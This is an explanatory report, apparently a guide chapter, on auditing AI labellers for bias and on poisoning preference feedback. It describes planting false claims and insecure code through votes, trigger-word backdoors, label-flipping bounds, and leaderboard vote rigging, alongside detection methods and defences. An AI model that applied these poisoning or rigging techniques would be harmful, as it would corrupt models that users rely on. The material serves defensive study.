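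Over a whole dataset, the developer should count how often swapping the order of the answers changes the labeller's choice, and how many of those changes favour each position. For example, a labeller sees 1,000 comparisons in both orders. It picks the same answer both times in 850, whichever comes first in 120, and whichever comes second in 30. Random inconsistency would split the last 150 roughly evenly, so the surplus of first choices points to position bias. If the developer always listed a new model's answers first, this labeller would prefer them in 54.5% of comparisons with an equally good old model.

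To test for length bias, which swapping the order of the answers can't detect, a developer can pad an answer with sentences that repeat what it already says and ask the labeller to choose between the two versions. The developer can also count how often the labeller picks the longer answer, as with human labellers. If people pick the longer answer equally often on the same items, the AI labeller has reproduced their preference, and the developer has to decide whether to train on it.

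A third bias is towards related models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI judge favours models trained on its own writing. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction training because that training might have exposed the smaller models to other models' answers. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned models against one another on the benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

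The preference leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers being compared, as a percentage of that average. If each student wins 62% of the time under its own teacher and 38% under the other, its average is 50% and the score is 24%.

| Teachers, also acting as judges | Score with Mistral students | Score with Qwen students |
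|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias grew with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data and was strongest in the smallest students and on subjective questions. Correcting for answer length didn't remove it. AlpacaEval 2.0 greatly reduces the effect of length, yet its scores for the two pairs that include Gemini were all between 18% and 20%.

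A score near zero doesn't prove that the judges are fair. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may favour the same style, so both would favour both students. The obvious remedy is to use an unrelated labeller, but a developer often can't tell which models are related because most companies don't disclose their training data. The developer can still check for favouritism directly by having people judge a sample of the same comparisons. If people pick a model's responses 50% of the time and the AI labeller picks them 58% of the time, the developer shouldn't use that labeller to rank or train the model.

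Adding examples labelled by people to the prompt can reduce bias. When Granqvist and colleagues did this for Gemini 3.1 Pro, its average match with the experts rose from 0.80 to 0.86 on ten held-out questions, on a scale where a one-step error scores 0.5. Its disagreements about completeness fell from seven to five, but this count seems to cover all 30 questions, including the 20 used as the source of the examples, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller.

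### The alternative annotator test

An audit of an AI labeller starts with people labelling a random sample of the items it will judge, without seeing its verdicts. The developer then has to decide whether the AI labeller is good enough, and can't do so from its rate of agreement with people alone, because people sometimes disagree with one another too.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the AI with each person in turn:

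1. At least three people and the AI label the same items. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough, and each person should label at least 30.
2. The developer sets one person aside. For each item, it works out how many of the remaining people chose the same label as the AI, and how many chose the same label as the person set aside.
3. Whoever matches more of them is closer on that item. Equal matches are a tie.
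4. A t-test checks whether the person's lead over the AI is smaller than an allowance called ε (epsilon), which reflects how much cheaper the AI is.
5. The developer repeats this for every person and corrects for having run several tests.
6. The AI passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

Here is an invented example with 100 comparisons, three labellers and an allowance of 0.1.

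| Person set aside | AI closer | Person closer | Tie | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5 | 10 | 85 | 0.099 |
| Ben | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0.014 |
| Cara | 14 | 10 | 76 | 0.003 |

For Ben the lead is zero. Its standard error is 0.045, so t is (0 − 0.1) / 0.045, or about −2.2, which gives the p-value of 0.014. The correction compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The AI therefore succeeds against Cara and Ben but not Ada, and passes with two out of three. ("Person closer" is the same in every row because, with two options and three people, a person can come out ahead only when all three agree and the AI doesn't.)

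The outcome here depends on the allowance, ε. If it were zero, the AI wouldn't succeed against anyone. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled labellers and 0.2 for experts, and found that nearly every model failed below 0.05 and passed above 0.3. The test is therefore more lenient when the people are experts, because replacing them saves more money. That makes sense for routine work, but a developer labelling dangerous answers may care more about mistakes than savings and should choose a smaller allowance before seeing the results.

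Six models from 2024 took the test on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. MT-Bench, in which experts compare two conversations with chatbots, is the most like ordinary preference labelling of the ten tasks. No model passed on it with a plain prompt, even with the allowance at 0.2.

The test needs identifiable people who have each labelled dozens of the same items, and many labelling projects don't have them. Omar and colleagues offer a version that needs only three human labels per item, from anyone. A program draws items at random with replacement, takes three human labels for each, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then swaps one of the three labels for the AI's, recalculates alpha, and repeats all of this hundreds of times. By default, the AI passes if the swap raises disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10% in at least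 95% of the repetitions. If human alpha is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60 and may rise by 0.06, so alpha with the AI has to stay above about 0.34.

In simulations, this version accepted 88% of the models that were better than the people when it used 100 items, and 98% when it used 200. It accepted fewer than 5% of those that were worse. On real data, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 if each could use its best prompt. The higher figure is somewhat inflated, because a model with several attempts is more likely to pass by luck.

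On MultiPref, agreement between human labellers, measured by alpha, was 0.28. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33, while GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24 and Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12. AI labellers can do poorly even on tasks where people agree closely. On a dataset about loneliness, human alpha was 0.90, and replacing one person with any of the models lowered it to 0.61 or less.

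An AI labeller that passes is an acceptable substitute for one of these people, but its labels may still be wrong because it may share their mistakes. Audits of factual labels therefore also need gold questions checked by experts.

Rare labels also need a separate check. Calderon and colleagues describe a set of summaries that people gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B was the only model that gave top scores almost as often, and it passed the test for consistency. But across the whole dataset, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Similarly, a safety labeller that calls almost everything safe could pass while missing most harmful answers.

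### Sending doubtful items to people

A developer can let the AI label most items and send the rest to people. To choose the cutoff, the developer can sort the audit sample by the AI's probability for its chosen answer, averaged over both orders of showing the answers. In this invented example, 2,000 comparisons each have two human labels.

| AI's probability for its choice | Items | AI matches a person | Second person matches | Who should label |
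|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 1,200 | 83% | 80% | AI |
| 0.70 to 0.89 | 500 | 67% | 66% | AI |
| Below 0.70 | 300 | 50% | 57% | People |

The developer should compare the AI's match rate in each band with the rate at which people agree with each other in that band. On a band of harder items, the AI's 67% match rate is at least as good as a second person's, though it is below the 73% on which people agree overall. The AI is guessing in the lowest band, so people label those items, which make up 15% of the work.

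Whatever an item's probability, a person should judge it if the AI changes its choice when the answers swap places, belongs to the same family as one of the models being compared, or refuses to judge. In the drug discovery study, a content filter blocked Claude Opus 4.7 on two of the 30 questions, probably because they mentioned drugs and chemical reactions. Dropping such items would remove some of the most sensitive cases from the training data.

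Disagreement between AI models is a weak sign of disagreement between people. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared the items on which models strongly disagreed with those on which people did, and found an overlap below 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models' own judgements of how hard an item was to judge didn't predict human disagreement either. Larger models may do better, but a developer shouldn't assume that the items its models agree on are uncontroversial.

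The developer should therefore also send people a small random sample, perhaps 2%, of the items that the AI labelled confidently. Otherwise nobody would see the AI's confident mistakes, which do the most damage because they enter the training data unchecked.

### Repeating the audit after every change

A small change to the prompt can turn a good AI labeller into a bad one, or the reverse. Calderon and colleagues added four worked examples to a prompt for judging emotional support given to queer teenagers. The share of human labellers that Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded against rose from 2% to 61% on average. For GPT-4o, the same change cut the share from 55% to 3%.

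A new version of the model can have just as large an effect, so the developer should use a fixed version where the provider offers one and store its name and the full prompt with every label. If the model version or any part of the prompt changes, including the rubric or the examples, the developer should repeat the audit before adding new labels to the old ones. Part of the audit sample should stay the same each time to show what changed, and the rest should be new, because a prompt tuned on the old items will look better on them than it is.

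A provider may also change a model without announcing it. Having the model relabel a hundred stored items every week is a cheap way to detect this, since a sudden drop in agreement with its earlier labels means something has changed.

### When people themselves disagree

If human agreement is very low, passing the audit means little. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, an AI that labelled at random never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but sometimes passed when it was lower. They recommend testing only when alpha is at least 0.2. If it is below 0.2, the developer should find out why people disagree before deciding who should do the labelling.

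When human labellers agree moderately, an AI labeller can pass the test by siding with the largest group. The researchers checked for this in DICES-350, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations that records labellers' age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when all the labellers were pooled. When each of 13 demographic groups was tested separately, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them, and the other three models failed among Latinx labellers. Testing by group requires at least three labels per item from every group, so a developer has to plan for it when recruiting labellers.

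An AI labeller can also be too consistent when the aim is to preserve a range of values. In 49 of the 71 passes, replacing a person with the AI raised agreement. Higher agreement is good on questions with right answers, but on questions of taste it may mean that the AI is erasing minority views. Omar and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version of the test that also fails a model if it raises agreement too much.

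The developer can also compare the AI's probabilities with how people voted. If six people out of ten prefer A, the AI's probability for A should be close to 0.60. A probability of 0.95 would favour the same answer but overstate how much people agree. An AI labeller that passes this check can supply vote shares for training. If it fails, people should keep labelling those questions. Calderon and colleagues give offensive language as a case where vote shares matter, because often only one labeller, frequently from an underrepresented group, recognises the offence.

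## What manipulated feedback can do to a model

Feedback poisoning means giving false or strategic feedback to change what a model learns. Gold questions soon catch a labeller who always picks the worst answer, but a poisoner usually wants a narrow change, such as making the model mention a brand in shopping advice or repeat a false claim about tap water. The poisoner benefits if the model otherwise behaves normally, because then nobody looks for a cause.

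### What different attackers control

A preference example consists of a prompt, one or more answers and a label. A paid labeller usually controls only the label. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, consider this arguably the most realistic threat to preference training. Their attacker receives a prompt and two answers, can't edit them, and can record either verdict. (Some projects also ask labellers to write prompts, which gives them as much control as a user.)

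An ordinary user writes the prompt and votes on the reply, but the model writes the reply. A user who wants to train the model to claim that boiling removes lead must therefore first get it to write a reply that says so, and then upvote that reply.

An insider, such as an employee of the developer or its labelling vendor, may be able to write whole training examples. Anyone who contributes to a public dataset that the developer later downloads can do the same. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) tested such an attack at the stage where a model imitates sample answers. They paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with toxic, stereotyped replies and added them to ordinary training data. When these pairs made up 1% of the data, a one-billion-parameter Llama model became markedly more toxic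 in its answers to prompts in that dialect. Its answers to the same prompts in Standard American English changed comparatively little, so a developer who tested only standard English would have missed the problem.

Insiders can also delete examples, which Abbas and colleagues count as a form of poisoning. A labeller can do the same on a small scale by skipping every comparison on one topic.

| | Paid labeller | Ordinary user | Insider |
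|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Usually can't change it | Writes it | Can write or edit it |
| Answers | Can't change them | Can steer the model towards one | Can write or edit them |
| Label | Chooses it | Votes | Can set or change it |
| Limit on volume | Share of the labelling work | Number of accounts and any cap on votes | Access rights and review by colleagues |
| Knowledge of the training | The guidelines | Mostly what is public | Possibly the full dataset and the reward model |

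### Tay and the first attacks on preference data

The best-known case of users turning a public system against its operator predates the use of RLHF for chatbots. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. Within a day users had it posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but he didn't explain how Tay turned conversations into later replies. Some of the worst posts came from a feature that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed, which requires no learning. Other offensive posts were not direct repetitions, and Microsoft's account leaves it unclear how much of that behaviour Tay had picked up from users. The episode is good evidence that groups will organise to corrupt a chatbot, but it reveals little about how votes can change a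 model's weights.

Researchers later tested attacks on preference data directly. In RankPoison (2024), as Abbas and colleagues summarise it, a malicious labeller reverses selected labels to make the model write longer answers. The trained model wrote longer answers, with little damage to its alignment on other prompts. In another version, it wrote unusually long answers only when a prompt began with a particular word. Length is a convenient target for an attacker because many honest labellers also favour longer answers, so the malicious labels resemble theirs.

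*PoisonBench* (2024) provides standard tests for two kinds of attack. In content injection, the attacker tries to make the model mention something, such as a brand or a politician. In alignment deterioration, the attacker tries to damage a quality such as helpfulness whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. The paper reports that the effect on the model was log-linear in the amount of poisoned data. Going from 1% to 2% therefore does as much as going from 5% to 10%, and each additional poisoned example does less damage than the last. The models also responded to variations of the trigger that weren't in the training data, so filtering out one suspicious trigger word may not solve the problem.

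The attackers in these studies could change labels or supply poisoned training data. An ordinary user cannot change or poison other people's data, and many developers assumed that everyone else's votes would outweigh one user's.

### Planting a claim with prompts and votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) tested that assumption. Its attacker has an ordinary account and can only write prompts and vote on the replies. In the main experiment, the attacker tried to make the model treat the "wag", an invented animal, as real. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with KTO, which learns from single upvotes and downvotes. Of the 2,000 training examples, 10% came from the attacker and the rest from a public preference dataset that stood in for ordinary users.

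The attacker words the prompts so that the model makes the false claim in only some of its replies, then upvotes only those. The variation matters because the attacker can't upvote a claim the model never makes, and upvoting one it always makes would teach it little. KTO tends to ignore examples that conflict very strongly with the model's current probabilities, but this doesn't prevent the attack, because the model was already fairly likely to make the false claim.

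After training, the researchers asked about wags without the attacker's wording and gave the model two statements to choose from. The model had picked the false one 5% of the time before the attack and picked it 51% of the time afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also contained the question. Since 51% is about chance, the weaker version of the attack destroyed the model's knowledge that wags aren't real but didn't make it consistently choose the false statement.

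The team repeated the attack with false financial news and with insecure code. The code looked normal but switched off a check that protects a connection from eavesdroppers. They also ran a version in which the attacker could insert whole examples.

| Attacker and target | False or insecure option chosen in multiple-choice questions | Produced in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insider, false claims | 97% | 93% |
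| User, fictional animal | 51% to 65% (5% before) | Model went back to its original answers |
| User, false financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | Model went back to its original answers |
| User, insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The last column matters more to real users, who seldom ask a chatbot to choose between two statements. By poisoning 10% of 2,000 examples, the insider got false claims into almost every open-ended answer. The user failed to do this in every combination the team tried with up to 5,000 examples and up to 40% of them poisoned. The user's false claims appeared only in a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, where they were in 16% of open-ended answers.

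Insecure code was the exception. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour a behaviour it has already learned than to teach it a new fact that contradicts its earlier training. If they are right, developers should worry less about invented animals and more about bad habits that are already common in the training data, such as careless code. The claim that boiling removes lead might also be common there, since plenty of people believe it.

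### Why ordinary votes and benchmarks didn't help

The researchers varied the amounts of ordinary and poisoned feedback in the financial news experiment to test whether honest votes would outweigh dishonest ones, as developers often expect. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data. With 10,000 ordinary examples, at a ratio the paper gives as 1 poisoned example to 100 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

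Hillel and colleagues suspect that this is because the poisoned votes all push the model in the same direction, while most ordinary votes have nothing to do with the subject. Suppose an attacker casts 100 votes for the claim that boiling removes lead. Other users cast 10,000 votes, but only five are about lead and the rest are about recipes, essays and holiday plans. The attacker has then cast about 1% of all the votes but about 95% of the votes on lead.

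Low voting rates make this easier. Meta's users left hearts on about one message in 1,000. At that rate, it takes about 1.8 million messages to collect 1,800 honest votes, while one determined person could cast 200 dishonest votes in a day.

This is consistent with Wu's finding that it takes a large share of false labels to halve the reward signal, because that finding describes damage to the reward model as a whole. Someone can plant one claim while leaving nearly all of the reward signal intact.

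Benchmarks missed the attack for a similar reason. The team used TinyMMLU, a short version of a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. The score was 63.2% before training and 62.9% after it in the insider experiment, stayed at about 60% in the main user experiment, and rose by about two points in the financial news experiment. A general exam has no questions about wags or last week's stock market, so a model can learn a falsehood about either without its score falling. A drop in the score can reveal a clumsy attack that damages the model broadly. To find a planted claim, a developer needs to ask questions about the subjects that someone would want to lie about, before and after each update. At least some should be open-ended, because the multiple-choice questions made the attack on facts look stronger than it was and the attack on code look slightly weaker.

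### How far the experiments generalise

These results come from models with 7 billion parameters. The researchers also tested the first step of the attack on GPT-5, which produced the false content in 43% of 150 replies. They never trained GPT-5 on the resulting votes, so this shows only that a user can get a much more capable model to write something an attacker would want to upvote.

Hillel and colleagues simulated both the ordinary users and the attacker, using a program to create the attacker's prompts, replies and votes. A real service might cap votes per account, discard near-identical prompts or leave out conversations in which the user dictated the reply. The team acknowledges that commercial systems may have safeguards it can't evaluate, and it presents no evidence that the attack has worked on a commercial system.

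The paper's newest version adds a test with DPO, which trains on pairs of answers. It reports 11% for false choices in multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended answers, and describes these effects as comparable to those with KTO. They look much weaker, at least on the multiple-choice questions, where KTO gave 51% to 65%. The wording leaves unclear whether 11% is the rate after training or the increase. The attack isn't unique to KTO, but how well it works may depend heavily on the training method.

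The range of subjects was narrow too: two imaginary animals, four pieces of false economic news and one coding fault. Ordinary users would probably give little feedback on any of these. On a popular subject, many honest users would vote against the attacker, so dilution might work better.

### How many false labels an attacker needs

Experiments can show that an attack worked, but not that a smaller one would have failed. Several papers have tried to calculate how many false labels an attacker needs. They represent each answer as a list of numbers, called features, and assume that its score is a weighted sum of them. Real language models are more complicated, so the results help show what affects the number of labels needed but aren't reliable safety margins.

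Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study an attacker who adds invented comparisons to a clean dataset to bring the model's overall behaviour close to a chosen target. The attacker knows the clean data, the starting model and the training method, and can write answers with any features needed. For RLHF, the researchers prove that the attacker can succeed with a number of invented comparisons roughly proportional to the size of the clean dataset.

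That number is very large. For single-turn conversations and a target whose scores for any two answers differ by at most two points, it is about seven invented comparisons for each clean one. The proof shows only that this many comparisons are enough, not that fewer would fail. The paper also gives a minimum for DPO, but it shrinks as the clean dataset grows and eventually becomes uninformative. So these results don't prove that a large dataset is safe.

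Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, consider someone who can only reverse existing labels in a dataset for DPO. During training, each comparison pulls the model's weights in some direction. In this simplified setting, reversing a label changes the pull by a fixed amount, however far training has got. The attacker therefore has to find a set of reversals that together cancel the clean data's pull away from the target. If G is the strength of that pull and β is the setting that keeps a DPO model close to its starting point, then

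number of reversed labels ≥ G / (2β)

If G is 30 and β is 0.1, the attacker has to reverse at least 150 labels. More clean data raises this minimum only if it increases G, and comparisons on unrelated subjects may add almost nothing to G. This is consistent with the user experiments, where diluting the manipulated feedback failed, although those experiments used a different training method and a different kind of attacker.

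The minimum is higher if the reversals pull in different directions and so partly cancel one another. If the greatest overlap between any two reversals is 0.1, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (pulling along the same line), a second formula in the paper rules out every attack with fewer than 470 reversals. But a single pair of nearly identical comparisons raises the greatest overlap to almost 1, which brings the minimum back down to about 150. Large preference datasets probably contain many such pairs. An attack of a given size may also be impossible even if the formula doesn't rule it out.

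The paper's experiments test whether an attacker can find the right labels to reverse. In one, Yang and colleagues took 50 comparisons from a public dataset, picked seven at random and set the target to the result of reversing those seven. Both of their search methods found exactly those seven. This shows that the search works when a small attack exists, but there may be no set of reversals that achieves an attacker's specific harmful aim.

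An attacker may also be able to achieve the same effect by reversing fewer labels. Kusaka and colleagues show that when comparisons far outnumber the reward model's features, many different sets of labels produce the same reward model. For example, if a reward model depends only on length, reversing three labels on pairs that differ by 100 words has the same effect as reversing one label on a pair that differs by 300 words. Their method takes any planned set of reversals and looks for a smaller set with the same effect. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) use the same idea for defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, removing or downweighting the pairs where a reversal would have the most effect.

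Kusaka's attacker can see the whole labelled dataset and, in the proofs, can shift the probability of each label by any fraction. The other papers also assume the attacker knows all the clean data. An insider might know nearly that much, but a labeller normally sees only their own assignments. If the developer assigns comparisons at random instead of letting labellers choose them, a dishonest labeller can't pick the most damaging ones from the whole dataset and will usually have to reverse more labels than the theoretical minimum.

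## Detecting coordinated feedback and limiting its effect

Random assignment doesn't stop a dishonest labeller from recruiting friends or opening more accounts. Feedback is coordinated when several seemingly independent accounts or labellers act together or are run by one party. Ordinary quality checks tend to miss this because colluders agree with one another.

Suppose five labellers judge the same 100 comparisons, each with a correct answer. Two labellers are honest and independent, and each is right 85% of the time. The other three coordinate in a group chat. On 90 of the comparisons, one of them judges with the same 85% accuracy and the other two copy the answers. On the remaining 10, which are about water filters, all three vote for the wrong answer.

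| Pair | How often they agree |
|---|---|
| Two honest labellers | 74.5% |
| One honest labeller and one colluder | 69% |
| Two colluders | 100% |

Average agreement across the ten pairs of labellers is 79%. Five honest labellers would agree only 74.5% of the time, so the collusion raises the project's agreement score. Each colluder agrees with the other four labellers 84% of the time on average, while each honest labeller does so only 70% of the time. A manager who removed the two labellers with the lowest agreement would therefore remove both honest ones.

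The Dawid-Skene model, which assumes independent errors, does no better. The three identical votes always form a majority of five, so the model's estimates settle on the colluders' choices as the truth. It rates the colluders as 100% accurate and the honest labellers as 69% accurate, when the real figures are 76.5% and 85%. All ten labels about water filters are wrong. A majority vote of five honest labellers would have got about 97% of them right.

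### Signs that accounts act together

| Signal | How to look for it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same items at the same time | Count how often two accounts rate the same item within minutes of each other | A link in a newsletter, or two labellers on the same shift |
| Near-identical prompts | Compare embeddings, or search for unusual phrases that several accounts use | A class assignment or a popular template |
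| Shared devices, addresses or payment details | Match login and payout records | A family, a library or an office network |
| Errors that all favour one side | Compare votes with those of a trusted panel | An unusual but sincere taste |
| A burst on one topic | Compare this week's votes on the topic with earlier weeks | Something in the news |

Payment details are especially useful with paid labellers, who can easily vary their votes but need somewhere to receive their wages. It also helps to look at the direction of an account's errors as well as their number. Suppose an account disagrees with a trusted panel, a group of people whom the developer has recruited and checked directly, on 20 comparisons involving one brand of kettle, and 18 of those disagreements favour the brand. If the account were just careless, its errors would be equally likely to favour or disfavour the brand, and a split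 at least this favourable would happen about once in 5,000 cases. But among 10,000 careless accounts, about two would look this bad by chance.

### Finding groups in a graph of accounts and items

A developer can draw accounts on one side of a graph and items on the other, and connect each account to every item it has rated. Ordinary users' connections are scattered, while a group that votes together forms a dense block in which many accounts connect to the same few items.

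A program can find such a block by starting from one item with a burst of votes and listing the accounts that cast them. It then looks for other items on which most of those accounts voted within an hour of one another, drops the accounts that did not vote with the rest, and repeats this until the group stops changing.

The best-known methods come from social networks. CopyCatch, which Alex Beutel and colleagues published in 2013, searches for "lockstep" behaviour. According to *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017), Facebook used it to find groups of users who liked the same set of pages within a short time. SynchroTrap, from 2014, clusters accounts that perform similar actions at similar times, and its operator can adjust the time window and the degree of similarity.

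Fraudsters often also like ordinary pages as camouflage. *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox* (2014) points out that this doesn't help against CopyCatch, which ignores connections outside the block. But the operator has to decide how small a block is worth finding, and smaller attacks escape. The like-farm study found that some farms evaded even the graph methods it tested, by avoiding lockstep and liking seemingly random pages. Catching them took a classifier that examined what the accounts posted.

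Coordination is harder to detect in chatbot feedback because users mostly vote on replies in their own conversations and so have no items in common. The developer has to group replies by topic, or by near-identical prompt, and treat each group as one item. Paid labellers share items, but the developer chooses which ones, so rating the same items is little evidence of coordination, and the ratings they give matter more.

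*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) proposes a method for detecting groups whose members each look ordinary. It first measures how far the ratings depart from normal, and only then looks at which accounts voted. Suppose that 60% of votes on a topic are normally thumbs-up, and that one week 80% of 50 votes are. Honest samples of 50 votes would miss 60% by 0.055 on average, so the method subtracts that from the gap of 0.20 and records 0.145 as the evidence for that week. The developer then looks up who voted and adds 0.145 to an account's score for each vote it cast. An honest user who voted that week gets the same addition, but ordinary weeks are as likely to lower a score as to raise it, while an account that repeatedly votes in distorted weeks builds up a high score.

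The team tested this by planting invented accounts in real Amazon review histories. They measured accuracy as how often a planted account scored higher than a comparison account, so guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose from 50% to 80% when the same fake reviews were spread over fewer accounts, so that each posted more. In a test that mixed two styles of coordination, combining this score with a count of how often accounts acted together gave 87% accuracy, compared with 75% for the better of the two signals alone.

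An accuracy of 87% means that a planted account ranks below an ordinary one about one time in eight. That is good enough to decide which accounts a person should review first, but not to ban accounts automatically. Guo and colleagues say that a distorted rating doesn't establish coordination, and that their method isn't meant for one-off attacks or throwaway accounts.

### How many innocent accounts match by chance

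When many accounts are compared, some honest pairs will look suspicious because they made the same choice on every item they both rated. If honest raters agree 70% of the time, two of them will match on all of 30 shared items with probability 0.7³⁰, or about 0.00002. But 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, so if every pair shares 30 items, more than 1,100 honest pairs will match on all of them.

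With 60 shared items, the expected number of innocent matches falls to 0.03. Colluders who know about the test can disagree now and then, so the developer may want to allow for a few mismatches. But flagging pairs that agree on at least 57 of the 60 items raises the expected number of innocent matches to about 77.

The calculation also assumes that every pair of honest people agrees equally often, which is never true. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 accounts belong to people with very similar views, who agree with one another 90% of the time. They form only 19,900 pairs, but each pair matches on all 60 items with probability 0.0018, which gives about 36 innocent matches. The millions of other pairs produce only 0.03 in total, so almost every false alarm involves this 2% of users. More shared items would help, but slowly, and it would take about 94 to bring the group's innocent matches below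 one.

Easy items make the problem worse. If 95% of honest pairs agree on each item, about one pair in five will match on all 30. The developer should therefore leave out items on which nearly everyone agrees, and also look for matches other than opinions, such as a shared device or address. If only one honest pair in 1,000 has such a match, requiring it reduces the 36 false alarms to about 0.04. This assumes that people who share a device or address are no more likely to share views, which is probably false for married couples.

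Comparing each account with the majority takes far fewer tests than comparing every pair of accounts, but it still can't reliably separate fraudulent accounts from honest ones. *3D Arena* (2025), a site where people vote on AI-generated 3D objects, flags accounts whose votes depart so far from the consensus that chance would produce the same result less than once in 100,000 times. It flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts. Chance alone would lead to about 0.08 flagged accounts, so the 31 almost certainly did vote differently from other people, though they weren't necessarily fraudulent. An attacker can also pass the test by voting with the majority most of the time, so passing doesn't show that an account is "authentic", the site's word for the accounts it didn't flag.

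### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Researchers have studied coordinated voting most closely on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users see two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and vote on which is better. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to rank models from these votes. All the attacks below are simulations on past votes, so they did not affect the real ranking.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that keeping models anonymous gives little protection. For most models, a simple classifier based on word counts identified whether a reply came from a chosen model with over 95% accuracy. An attacker can send prompts until that model appears, then vote for it.

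| Change in the model's rank | Rigged votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

An attacker has to send many more prompts than it can cast votes for its own model, because Chatbot Arena picks models almost at random from more than a hundred and the attacker's model rarely appears. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that the attacker can also benefit from voting on other models. If its model is just behind model B, a vote for model C over B lowers B's score and can let the attacker's model overtake it. With 20,000 votes, this method raised models by about 10 places on average, compared with about four when the attacker voted only on its own model. The attacker's model gained at least five places even when it never appeared.

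Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, reached similar results with a much simpler rule, which is to vote for one's own model when it appears and otherwise for the weaker of the two models shown. On a dataset of about 100,000 votes, fewer than 2,000 rigged votes raised a model by two or three places. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Honest votes therefore dilute this attack more than they did the planted claims, probably because every vote on a leaderboard helps determine the same set of scores.

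These papers also tested defences.

| Defence | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend accounts that give the same response 100 times in a row | Removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack | Random votes avoid it |
| Flag accounts whose votes would be unlikely from an ordinary user | Caught attackers who voted randomly on other models | Making about 20% of votes ordinary cut detection to 20% and the gain by less than 15% |
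| Publish a slightly false ranking and flag accounts that follow it | Caught attackers who copied the published ranking to look normal | Misleads everyone who reads the ranking |
| Discard votes against a model that should win over 70% of the time | Cut the gain from 10 places to 6 | Also discards honest upsets |
| Give more weight to wins by strong models | Cut the largest gain from adding copies of other models from 15 places to 8 | The average gain rose slightly, from 2.7 to 2.8 places |

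The second defence flags accounts at a significance level of 1%, so it would also wrongly flag about 1 in 100 honest users. None of the defences stopped every attack. The 2025 leaderboard study concludes that a well-funded attacker could hire real people to cast votes, and that the realistic aim is to make attacks more expensive.

It estimates that attacking a site with no defences costs about $440, nearly all of it for building the classifier. If the site rejected repeated prompts, the attacker would need a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each, and the cheapest attack in the table above would cost about $53,000. That estimate now looks too high, because Min and colleagues found that a classifier trained on some prompts still worked well enough on new ones.

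One of the attacks that Fleisig and colleagues describe uses only honest votes. The attacker finds a language or subject in which a model does unusually well, writes prompts in it, and votes on the answers. In their simulation, adding votes on Hungarian prompts moved the model Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. They suggest giving each group of prompts equal weight, so that flooding one group gains nothing. But this would make small groups a better target. If 20 votes in Scots count as much as 50,000 in English, an attacker needs only a few votes in Scots to affect the ranking.

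### Caps, quarantine and weights

No detector catches every group, so the developer also has to limit what an undetected group can achieve. The simplest limit is a cap on votes. A cap of 10 votes per account turns an attack that needs 250 votes into one that needs 25 accounts. The leaderboard study gives a general formula:

cost of an attack = accounts needed × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of the classifier

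If an account costs $2, the 25 accounts cost only $50, so the cap is a weak deterrent unless accounts are hard to get. Requiring a phone number or an established login makes accounts more expensive for an attacker, while most honest users already have one. But the requirement may drive away people who would rather give feedback anonymously.

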